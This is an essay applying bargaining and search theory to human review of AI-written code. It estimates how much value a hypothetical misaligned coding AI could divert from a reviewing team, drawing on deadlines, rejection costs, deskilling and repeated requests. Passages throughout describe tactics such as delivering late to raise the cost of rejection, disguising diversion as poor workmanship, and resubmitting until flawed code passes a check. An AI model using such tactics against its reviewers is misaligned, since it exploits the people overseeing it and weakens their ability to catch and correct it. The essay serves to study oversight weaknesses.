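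The ultimatum game has no committee and little discussion. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any amount above zero. According to Palfrey, the most common offer is an equal split, and the average offer leaves the proposer with about 60%. He finds the same pattern in committee games that continue after a rejection. Proposers have an advantage but take only part of what the theory allows, and some proposals fail.

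People also respond less to a change in the fallback than theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), pairs of subjects bargained over a sum while the amount each would receive without a deal varied from round to round. They responded only about half as much as predicted, both when they made simultaneous demands and when they bargained freely. Risk aversion could not explain this, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could.

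If that held for the migration team, a rejection cost of 20 would raise the diverted value by only about 10, from 30 to 40. This is only an illustration, because neither side in these games had the sole right to propose. But it suggests the formulas give an upper limit when the reviewer sees everything and the proposer is a person.

### Unfairness that the reviewer can see

Refusing money to punish a greedy proposer looks irrational if only money counts, but it strengthens the responder's position. A proposer who expects it has to offer more. The same effect is easy to add to the model. Suppose the reviewer feels an extra loss of u for every unit that it knowingly lets the proposer take. It then accepts if V − s − us is at least r, so the most the proposer can divert is

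s = (V − r) / (1 + u).

In an ultimatum game over 100, r is zero. If the average offer of 40 is exactly the least that responders will accept, then s = 60 and u is two thirds. An equally resentful migration team would let the AI divert 30 instead of 50. This calculation is rough because the offers may also reflect proposers' generosity or caution, in which case responders' resentment is weaker than this estimate.

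This resentment depends on seeing the division and knowing who chose it. A responder offered 10 out of 100 knows both. The migration team sees the administrator rights but not the reason for them, and engineers routinely find mistakes in each other's code without wanting to punish anyone. If the team treats the rights as a mistake, u is zero and the limit goes back up to 50. If it doesn't notice them, even that limit does not apply.

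Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game also takes the money away from the proposer. But rejecting one batch of code may cost the AI's supplier almost nothing, while the reviewer's employer bears the rejection cost. An engineer who refused the code out of anger would be spending the company's money and would have to explain the decision to a manager. The generous offers in ultimatum games are therefore unlikely to carry over to code. An AI that wanted to keep something for itself would do better to disguise that as poor workmanship than to ask for it openly.

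In Lupia's (1994) experiment, as Palfrey describes it, voters knew neither what the setter had proposed nor what the setter wanted, but they knew the setter had paid to make a proposal. Their votes suggest that they often drew correct conclusions from the setter's willingness to pay. A coding AI produces an output whenever someone asks for one, so a reviewer can infer very little about the AI's aims from the mere fact that it produced code.

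### Language models as proposers and voters

Organisations increasingly use AI to review AI, so it matters whether language models ever refuse bad offers. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups and instructed each copy to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted on it. If any representative voted no, every group received its fallback payoff.

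Each game had four possible plans. The plan that paid the proposer most left one other group worse off than the fallback, two compromises improved on the fallback for everyone, and the fourth plan was the fallback itself. In one game the payoffs were:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise that the second group requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan that the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
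| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The second representative voted no, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer received 41 but could have had 57 by offering the other compromise, which would have left all three groups better off. A setter following Romer and Rosenthal's model would have offered that plan.

The voters behaved as the theory predicts. In the main experiment, Ali ran 60 games with each of two versions of the proposer, for a total of 120 offers. Eighty-three offers would have left one group with fewer points, and that group's representative vetoed every one. The other 37 helped everyone, and all passed. An earlier set of 60 games gave nearly the same result, with 82 vetoes and 38 agreements.

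This record is less impressive because Ali selected the voter partly for the behaviour he then observed. Before the experiments, he screened candidate models and required them to reject all six losing offers in a test. The voters also saw their payoffs from the offer and the fallback side by side. A model that reviews code has to work out both payoffs, and many people in Oregon apparently got the fallback payoff wrong. Ali also didn't vary the cost of rejection, so the games show that the model rejects offers worse than its fallback, but not whether it would accept worse offers if the fallback were worse.

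The proposers did much worse. When they saw the payoffs and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, they reached an agreement in 6 of 60 games. When they also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, that rose to 31 of 60. Picking a plan at random would have put a compromise to the vote about half the time, so the extra help brought the model roughly up to chance. Offering what the other representative had asked for would have put a compromise to the vote in all 60 games.

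A proposer has leverage only if it can predict what the reviewer will accept, and Qwen3-Next-80B mostly could not. This is little reassurance, because the model is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a one-digit count next to each plan removed nearly half of its failures. Ali's proposers also made only one offer per game, so they could not learn from deadlocks as the buyer trained by Liu and colleagues did.

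The proposer and the voters were also copies of the same model, and they still vetoed each other's offers. But each copy had explicit instructions to look after a different group, so the result does not show that a copy would block code that served an aim it shared with the proposer.

Ali also compared voting rules, using GPT-4.1 in 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each made one group worse off than the fallback. When all three groups had to agree, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone. With the same offers and votes, requiring unanimity would have blocked all 15 harmful deals, because the group that stood to lose voted no each time. A company that lets a panel of AI reviewers decide by majority whether to accept AI-written code could therefore overrule the one reviewer that correctly worked out who would bear the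 loss. Giving that reviewer a veto avoids this, but in these games it also meant that 22 of 24 votes ended in the fallback, although every game contained a plan that would have left all three groups better off.

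## Delay and competitive deadlines

In the migration example, the team loses 20 by rejecting the AI's code on Thursday, nearly all of it from lateness. Rejecting the same code three weeks earlier would have lost the team almost nothing. Time adds to a rejection cost in different ways, which are worth calculating separately because a faster replacement, an earlier delivery and a slower rival each reduce a different part of that cost.

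### Three costs of time

A steady loss grows with every week of delay. A program that forecasts a shop's sales for the coming season is worth a little less each week it is late, because fewer orders remain for it to improve. If work loses a share d of its value each week and a replacement takes n weeks, rejecting costs

c = F × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ).

If the replacement loses 2% of its value each week, a six-week redo reduces that value by about 11%. With F = 70, the loss is about 8. A three-week redo would lose roughly half as much.

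The loss from missing a deadline comes all at once. Let B be the value of meeting the deadline, T the days a replacement takes and D the days left. Rejecting the AI's output loses B if T is greater than D, and nothing otherwise. If a replacement takes ten days, a reviewer can reject without loss fifteen days before the deadline, but loses all of B by rejecting three days before it. Cutting the replacement time to five days doesn't help the reviewer with three days left.

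A race loss depends on someone else's progress. If rejecting lowers the chance of being first from p₀ to p₁, and being first brings a prize W, then

c = (p₀ − p₁) × W.

A delay that lowers the chance of winning a prize of 200 from 50% to 45% has an expected cost of 10. If the late launch in the migration example also cost the team 10 in a race for a customer, c would rise from 20 to 30 and the AI could divert 60 instead of 50. The team would have to avoid counting the late launch twice.

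The race loss is the hardest of these to estimate because it depends on what the rival does. If the rival has to spend the same time on a redo, the chance stays at 50% and neither side has a race loss. But a company that expects its rival to accept flawed work will expect a large race loss from rejecting its own, and the rival may reason the same way.

### Why the moment of delivery matters

Nobody knows exactly how long a replacement will take, so in practice the deadline loss rises over several days. Suppose the team's engineers could need anything from five to fifteen days to write the migration by hand, with every length equally likely, and treat the whole 20 as the cost of missing the deadline. The expected rejection cost is then 20 times the chance that they finish late. With V = 100 and F = 70 as before, the day on which the code arrives determines how much the AI can divert:

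| Days left at delivery | Expected rejection cost c | Effective reversion point r | Most the AI can divert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 12 | 6 | 64 | 36 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 7 | 16 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

Each day of delay between fifteen and five days before the deadline is worth 2 to the AI. Review also takes time. If the team needs two days to read the code, and the code arrives with twelve days left, the team is in the position shown in the row for ten days.

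These figures are the same whether the AI held back finished code for a week, the task was hard, or the team sent the request late. A team that finds an innocent reason has learned something about the AI's aims, but its fallback is no better. If reviewers accept late work more readily, a model rewarded for acceptance might also pick up habits that use up time, such as handing everything over at the end instead of in parts, though this is conjecture.

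Fast AI systems can still lead to late work because people plan around their speed. If an AI can do in ten days what would take engineers sixty, and a manager sets the deadline to match the AI, engineers who reject its work and redo it by hand will miss the deadline even if the AI delivers on the first morning. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee complained that leaders assume AI can do a job in 40 minutes and leave the review out of their plans.

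More surveyed developers agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting code. Some interviewees said this is because AI makes it quick to build a design and see how it works. But a reviewer who first sees the design in finished code can object to it only by rejecting everything built on it, and by then the deadline is usually closer.

### Bargaining when waiting is costly

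Economists' standard account of delay in bargaining lets the second party make a counter-offer, which the migration team cannot do. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection they swap roles, and this continues until they agree. Each has a discount factor δ, which measures patience. With δ = 0.99, a share of the pie one round from now is worth 99% of the same share today.

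Call the players the proposer, P, and the reviewer, R, and let x be the share that P demands on its own turn. When R's turn comes, R has to leave P at least δP·x, since P could otherwise reject and get x a round later. R can therefore secure 1 − δP·x by waiting, which is worth δR(1 − δP·x) to R now. P offers exactly that much, so 1 − x = δR(1 − δP·x), and solving for x gives

x = (1 − δR) / (1 − δPδR).

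With δP = 0.99, the proposer's share is about 92% if δR is 0.90, 84% if δR is 0.95, and 50% if δR is also 0.99. A reviewer with δR = 0.90, who loses 10% of the value with each round, therefore keeps only about 8%. Rubinstein also proved that if each player instead loses a fixed amount per round, a first proposer who loses even slightly less than the other player takes everything. A first proposer who loses more gets only the amount that the other player loses per round.

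The outcome in this model therefore depends heavily on whether an AI loses anything by waiting. If it loses nothing, δP is 1 and the formula gives the proposer the entire pie against any reviewer who is even slightly impatient. A coding model has no payroll, penalty rate or launch date. It could still be impatient in effect, because a newer model may replace it before it gets what it wants, someone may discover what it is doing, and its supplier loses income while a customer waits. Nobody can directly observe δP for a language model, and a reviewer who assumes it is 0.99 when it is actually 1 will expect half of the pie and get nothing.

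### When the reviewer can only veto

The reviewer's patience hardly matters if the reviewer can't make a counter-offer. In *Modeling Bargaining*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) analyse a game in which the same player makes every offer and both players discount the future. The proposer takes the whole surplus, however impatient the proposer is. Let M be the most the reviewer could get in any round, and let δR be the reviewer's discount factor, which is below 1. Waiting a round for M is worth δR·M today, so the proposer never has to offer more than that. M therefore can't exceed δR·M, which means M must be zero.

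The pie here is whatever the output is worth above the reviewer's fallback, so the result agrees with the earlier formula, in which the AI leaves the reviewer with only r. Primo (2002), in *Rethinking Political Bargaining*, reached the same conclusion for politics. When one proposer can keep making proposals, neither time preferences nor the number of rounds changes the outcome of Romer and Rosenthal's single vote. A patient team that keeps sending the migration code back has no reason to expect a better version from an AI that knows r. Delay also hurts the team, because r falls as the contract runs out.

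The argument fails if neither side loses anything by waiting. Osborne and Rubinstein show that when neither side discounts the future, any division can result, because the reviewer can hold out forever for a fixed share and the proposer then does best to offer it. Any steady loss from waiting, however small, rules this out.

When the reviewer can make a counter-offer, its fallback affects the outcome only if it is worth more than the reviewer expects from bargaining. If the reviewer and the AI are splitting a value of 100 and both have a discount factor of 0.99, the reviewer expects about 50. Improving its fallback from 20 to 40 then changes nothing, because it would not use either. Under a pure veto, where the reviewer can only accept or reject, the same improvement takes 20 away from the AI.

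A fixed deadline can make the right to counter-offer worthless. In a bargaining game with a set number of rounds, if the players don't discount the future, whoever makes the last offer gets everything. If a team is allowed to propose its own changes but receives the AI's code on the last day, the AI has made the last offer.

*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* proves that, if both sides are patient, a proposer that doesn't know the reviewer's preferences can lose nearly all the advantage of being the only proposer. The proposer takes a rejection as a sign that the reviewer is demanding and improves its offer, and the reviewer holds out because it expects this. Under some conditions, however, the proposer can do as well as if it had committed to its future offers in advance. It first makes an offer that only the reviewers who can concede the least will accept, and then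 asks more of the rest. In either case, a team with one day left before a deadline can't hold out for a second offer.

### What people do under time pressure

Most experiments on time pressure give people less time to think, which is not quite the same as making them lose more by rejecting an output. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the migration team's position. It asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build working web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and the other half had four. A developer with one hour who discards the AI's code may not finish, which is a deadline loss.

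The developers with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of classified interactions and rejected it in 15.6%. Those with four hours reused it directly in 11.9% and rejected it in 22.8%. These shares are descriptive, and a language model assigned the categories, agreeing with human judges about 81% of the time. The developers with one hour also kept a larger share of the AI-written code, 15.2% against 5.2%, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.072). The study's main measure, an estimate of the fraction of work steps that the tool saved, was clearly higher with one hour, at 45% against 31%.

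In two other experiments, people could reject the advice without penalty. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half the images had a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

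Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) in each condition. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference is suggestive at best.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's output and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. Its errors lowered their accuracy at all three durations, but they did not accept those errors significantly more often when they had less time. The system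 made only two errors in each block of 26 pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Relying more on advice under pressure can be reasonable. When the pathology experts worked alone, their average error was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, it was 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it. In the model's terms, the countdown lowered F, and r with it. People who accept more under pressure may be judging their position correctly, but a proposer with other aims would exploit their greater willingness to accept. None of these experiments included such a proposer.

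Extra time does not help by itself. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked for a reasoned decision in either 10 or 30 minutes. People who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when the limit was 10 minutes, but worse ones when it was 30. The longer limit greatly improved the essays of those who began alone and did little for the others. If this carries over to code, a team that gets two more weeks from its database supplier gains little by spending them on the AI's draft, and more by first working out for itself what the migration should do.

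Higher stakes don't reliably make people less likely to defer to an AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose took longer over their decisions, yet tended to defer more often to an AI that was wrong. A race raises the stakes and shortens the time for review, so a company can't count on a decision's importance to make up for a rushed review.

### Competition and the time spent on checking

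In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing the safety of its models from months to days. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the newer o3 model had days. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI made the change to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called it reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

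OpenAI describes its testing more favourably. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, it says it gives outside organisations secure access to early versions of its models, including versions with fewer safeguards, so that they can probe the underlying abilities. This access can make a test more searching, and automated tests can do in a day what once took weeks. A shorter test therefore isn't necessarily worse, although people involved in the testing also described the process as less thorough.

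The complaint came up again in October 2026, when David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care, as reported in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had also shelved a model that autumn, so it does not always give in to the pressure to launch.

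According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson particularly criticized "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. The practice has some merit because use reveals faults that no test would find. It works best when the company can undo the harm, which is possible with clumsy code but not with a leaked customer database.

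In these cases, an AI model was under review, and the company's own staff wanted it approved. The cases are evidence that competition shortens review, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI gained anything from the hurry.

Pressure on the review of AI-written code is better documented, though much of it comes from inside the company. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 41% of developers said they felt pressed to review faster at least half the time. Since AI began helping to write code, 42% had felt this pressure more often and 13% less often. The survey also found that 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. Fewer than one in ten of those invited responded, and people who felt the pressure may have been more likely to respond.

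The interviewees said the pressure came from managers who expected more output, performance reviews that counted merged changes, and colleagues whose own work was waiting. One said of the people submitting changes that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Rejecting a change does delay a colleague's work, but the reviewer notices the colleague's impatience and may have no idea how much the delay matters. Reviewers also face this urgency along with a large volume of changes, which wears them down in ways that a single deadline does not.

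### Whether delay costs as much as it seems

The opposing view is that most delays do less harm than people expect at the time. Many deadlines are dates that somebody chose, and a launch that slips by a week often loses only a week's sales. People mistake this steady loss for a deadline loss. Suppose the migration team believes that missing Friday costs 20, but the database supplier would grant a two-week extension for 5. The team's true effective reversion point is 65. If it accepts code that leaves it with 50, it gives up 15 because nobody asked the supplier for an extension.

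Faulty work also takes time later. Suppose visible flaws in the AI's code reduce the team's payoff by 40, to 60, which is still 10 more than r = 50. If the code also needs repairs that the team did not foresee, and these reduce the payoff by 1 a month, the advantage is gone in ten months. Reviewers may give too little weight to such repairs because another team will have to make them, or because nobody will connect them with a decision made on a busy day. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix for an email product that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people view mail about 99% of the time, which the team noticed only after the code had gone in.

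Research is mixed on whether accepting AI-generated code quickly creates more work later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites studies in which such code traded quality for speed and added technical debt, the future work that shortcuts in code create. It also cites a controlled experiment that found no such penalty when other developers later extended code written with AI help. The effect therefore depends on the code, and a team facing a deadline often can't tell which kind it has.

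Some delays are harmful. The database contract does end on Friday, and a company that comes second in a race may lose the customer for good. The opposing view is strongest when nobody has tried to measure the harm a delay would do, which is common because a reviewer under pressure has little time to ask.

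## Redoing the work by hand or asking the same AI again

A team that rejects the AI's migration code still has to move its customer records. Unless another system is available, its engineers have to write the migration themselves or ask the same AI for another version. The hand-written code is worth 70 in the running example, assuming the engineers can still write it. Research on people who stop using AI gives some idea of whether they can. Asking the AI again usually takes much less work, but how much it helps depends on why the first version was bad.

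### What it costs to work without AI

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was measuring how AI affects developers' speed when it found that many would no longer risk having to do some tasks by hand. In early 2025, it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI. In a larger experiment that began that August, 57 developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they had to do without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, and another finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done by hand.

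METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, and it judges that the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks. On the remaining tasks, AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for developers who had been in the first experiment and 4% for new recruits, though either result could be chance. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the missing tasks are the ones on which developers expected AI to help most. Rejecting the AI's work also loses the most time on those tasks, so a company that estimated this loss from the average speed-up would underestimate it for the work it is most likely to give to an AI.

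Part of the cost of rejecting the migration code falls on the engineer who reviews it rather than on the company. Suppose rejection costs the company 20, but the engineer would also have to write the replacement, and dreads that job as much as a further loss of 10. If the engineer decides whether to accept the code, the AI can divert 60 instead of 50, and the company loses the extra 10.

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks, giving economists an early chance to study what happens when everyone loses a tool at once. They compared the activity of programmers in Italy and elsewhere on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital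 Technology* (2023) found that developers who belonged to an organisation were about 50% less likely to release software in the first two business days but soon recovered, and that their total activity did not change systematically. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), experienced developers produced about as much as before overall and slightly less on routine work such as debugging.

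These are small losses, but in 2023 ChatGPT mostly answered questions while the programmer wrote the program. Programmers could also get around the ban with a virtual private network. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* follows more than 100,000 developers through later generations of tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or recorded changes to code, by 40%. The cumulative gain rose to 140% once developers also adopted interactive agents, and to 180% once they added autonomous ones. With all three, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. If giving up the tools simply undid those gains, developers would make 64% fewer commits but only 23% fewer releases. The migration team needs one working migration, so the 23% figure is probably closer to its situation, although the study observed developers adopting AI, not giving it up.

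Outages show how far people rely on a tool, but not always what they lose without it. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied ChatGPT outages. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches. The drop is evidence that investors depended on ChatGPT, but not that they lost anything without it, since an investor who waits an hour to trade may lose nothing.

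In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic, took ChatGPT down again. To study a longer interruption, Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to work without language models for four days and keep a diary (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). The participants often lowered their standards instead of spending more time on a text. They also postponed or dropped tasks, and one worked overtime. In the model's terms, lower standards reduce F, and delay and overtime raise c.

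Participants in the diary study also tended to underestimate how long tasks would take by hand. A team that makes this mistake sets its effective reversion point too high and may reject code it should have accepted. A method used by Epoch AI, a research group, could help with these estimates. Epoch asked three leading AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex software without AI tools. A team could do the same before reviewing, as long as it didn't ask the model whose work was under review.

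All these studies took AI away for everything, whereas a team that rejects one piece of code can still use AI to look things up, write tests or draft the next job. A single rejection therefore sets the team back less than the studies suggest. But if the team rejects the code because it suspects that the AI has other aims, it has reason to distrust the AI's tests and explanations too, which brings it closer to working without AI, as people in the studies did.

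### The work that people still do

People who still do part of the work themselves are better placed to take over the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of their work the company's own researchers have handed to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%. People still had to step in on more than half of the shorter tasks and about two thirds of the longer ones.

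These shares don't measure how many hours people spent, since stepping in can mean typing one hint or rewriting everything. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) quotes the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

The averages combine kinds of work with very different results. Agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers presumably get more practice at writing that code than at monitoring training runs. If so, a company loses the ability to fall back on people earliest in the areas where its AI is best, which are also where people see the least reason to keep practising.

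OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answer gives a rough measure of how bad the researchers think losing the agents altogether would be. They would give up a lot for systems that still need help with over half of their two- to four-hour tasks. An AI can evidently have considerable leverage over an organisation long before it can do all of the organisation's work.

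### Skill loss as a loss of fallback

If people lose the ability to do a task because an AI usually does it, F falls, and the AI can divert more without changing what it does. Some participants in the diary study described this kind of loss. A junior developer said that habitual copying and pasting had made them "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and did not expect to be able to. For that student, doing the work by hand is already below the threat threshold, the level at which a fallback is unusable.

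Self-descriptions are weak evidence, and medicine has better measurements. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 Polish study of doctors who had begun to use AI that points out possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations done without it afterwards. Because the study compared two periods, another change between them, such as a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

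Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The odds of finding one in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), unadjusted for differences between patients.

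The fall in the Polish study corresponds to odds about 0.73 times as high, just outside that interval. The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a loss that large among experienced doctors, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The studies also counted different kinds of growth, and most of the Norwegian doctors used the AI for only about 100 to 300 examinations. Years of use might have more effect. So might an AI that does the whole job, since these doctors still carried out every examination themselves.

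Even a moderate loss of skill would matter to the migration team because it would lower F and raise c. In the earlier example, engineers needed between 5 and 15 days to write the migration, and missing the deadline meant a loss of 20. With 12 days left, c was 6 and the AI could divert 36. Suppose that engineers who are out of practice take 50% longer, between 7.5 and 22.5 days. The chance of finishing late rises from 30% to 70%, so c is 14 and the AI can divert 44. If their code is also worse, so that F falls from 70 to 60, the AI can divert 54.

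Redoing work by hand has benefits that partly make up for the delay. People in the diary study said they understood their work better when they had to reason it through themselves. Occasionally rejecting the AI's output and doing the work by hand could therefore make a team better able to reject output later, but the manager dealing with this week's delay may not count that benefit.

### Asking again when attempts are independent

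The AI may take only minutes to generate another version, and the reviewer's effort is mostly in waiting for it and reading it. If the first version was bad by chance, the reviewer can use an exact rule from the economics of search to decide when to stop asking.

Let X be the value of a version to the team, and suppose that X varies at random from one attempt to the next. Each attempt costs c, which in this case is the whole rejection cost. The team should accept any version worth more than R, where

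c = E[max(X − R, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which one more attempt beats R, counting attempts that fall short as zero. Another attempt is worth making only if the version in hand is worth less than R, because only then is the expected gain greater than the cost.

If X is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the chance that it beats R is (100 − R)/100, and the average margin when it does is (100 − R)/2. Setting the product of the two equal to c gives c = (100 − R)²/200, so R = 100 − √(200c).

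| Cost of an attempt c | Accept anything above R | Average number of attempts | Average value accepted | Average value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 8 | 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 60 |
| 18 | 40 | 1.7 | 70 | 40 |

The value after costs always equals R, so R is the effective reversion point of a team whose only alternative is to ask again. Such a team gains a lot when each attempt costs less. At a cost of 2 per attempt, it can refuse four out of five versions and still be better off.

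The migration team can also write the code by hand, which is worth 50 to it after costs. If an attempt costs 18, R is below 50, so the team should turn to its engineers as soon as it rejects the first version. With 50 guaranteed, one more attempt adds 12.5 on average, so the team should ask again only if an attempt costs less than that. This assumes that writing the code by hand stays worth 50 while the team waits. Near a deadline that value falls, and a team that asks three times may no longer have time to do the work itself.

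### Asking again when every attempt has the same aims

The search rule assumes that the AI doesn't tailor its output to what the team will accept. Suppose instead that every version comes from a proposer that wants to divert as much as it can and knows what the team would gain and lose by rejecting. In 1971 the economist Peter Diamond showed how much difference this makes, using an argument about shops.

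Suppose every shop in a town charges $50 for the same lamp, customers would pay up to $100, and walking to another shop takes time worth $2 to them. One shop raises its price to $51. A customer already inside would lose $2 of time to save $1 by leaving, so they stay and pay. Every other shop can do the same, so the $50 price can't last. The same reasoning applies at every price below $100, so a town with a hundred shops ends up with the same $100 price as a town with one.

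Suppose a team expects the next version of an AI's code to leave it with 90, and another attempt costs 2. The team will then accept a version that leaves it with 88. But the AI can work this out when it writes the next version too, so the team should expect 88 from that version, which means it will accept 86 now. Repeating the argument lowers the figure until it reaches 50, below which the team would rather have its engineers write the code. An AI that follows this reasoning can offer 50 at the start, before the team has rejected anything.

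Against this proposer, the cost of another attempt doesn't affect the result unless it is exactly zero. Cutting that cost from 18 to 2 would raise R from 40 to 80 if attempts were independent, but here even a cut to one cent changes nothing. At zero, the team could hold out for 90. At any higher cost, it gets the value of its best different option and can improve its position only by improving that option, for instance with better-prepared engineers or another model.

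A single proposer that makes every offer gets the same result in the bargaining games that Osborne and Rubinstein analysed. In Diamond's version, the result holds even though the offers come from separate shops that don't talk to one another or remember their customers, and each does what is best for itself. Opening a new session, in which the AI has no record of the earlier rejection, therefore doesn't protect the team if the AI still has the same aims and the same information about the team.

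Copies of an AI could be even worse for the reviewer than Diamond's shops. If customers could see every price at once, the shops would undercut one another, because each wants the sale for itself. A team can similarly ask for ten versions and compare them. But copies that share an aim may be indifferent to which version the team picks, as long as every version serves that aim. They would compete only if each aimed to have its own version chosen, which might happen if training had rewarded a model for winning such comparisons.

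Asking again also gives bad code more chances to get past a check. In the earlier example of a test supplied by the AI, the strictest test the team needed let through 36% of bad code. If every version is bad and each has that chance of passing, at least one of three passes about 74% of the time, and at least one of five about 89%. A team that keeps asking until something passes is relying on a much weaker test than it thinks, and should be less confident in a version that passed on the fifth attempt.

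### When the AI has to guess what the reviewer will accept

Diamond's result depends on the proposer knowing the reviewer's limit. If the proposer has to guess, a patient reviewer can gain by holding out for a better offer, as Nageeb Ali, Navin Kartik and Andreas Kleiner showed in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*.

The economist Ronald Coase described this effect in 1972 for a seller who cannot promise to keep a price high. It also applies to the earlier example, in which the AI knows only that r lies between 40 and 80. With one offer, the AI does best to divert 30, and a quarter of reviewers refuse. If it can try again, it can infer from a refusal that r is probably above 70, so it does best to divert only 20 the second time, which everyone accepts. A team with r = 50 can foresee this. It gets 70 if it accepts the first offer and 80 if it waits, so it should wait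 as long as another attempt reduces its payoff by less than 10. Because other teams reason in the same way, the AI diverts little more than 20 if attempts take little time and effort. The team with r = 50 gets 80, which is 30 more than it would get from an AI that knew its limit.

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner's main result is that the proposer can sometimes escape this. Suppose an AI wants to rewrite all of an old program, and the team wants either 40% or 60% of it rewritten, but the AI doesn't know which. Either team will accept a rewrite only if it is at least as close to the team's ideal as leaving the program alone. A team that wants 40% will therefore accept up to 80%, and a team that wants 60% will accept even a complete rewrite.

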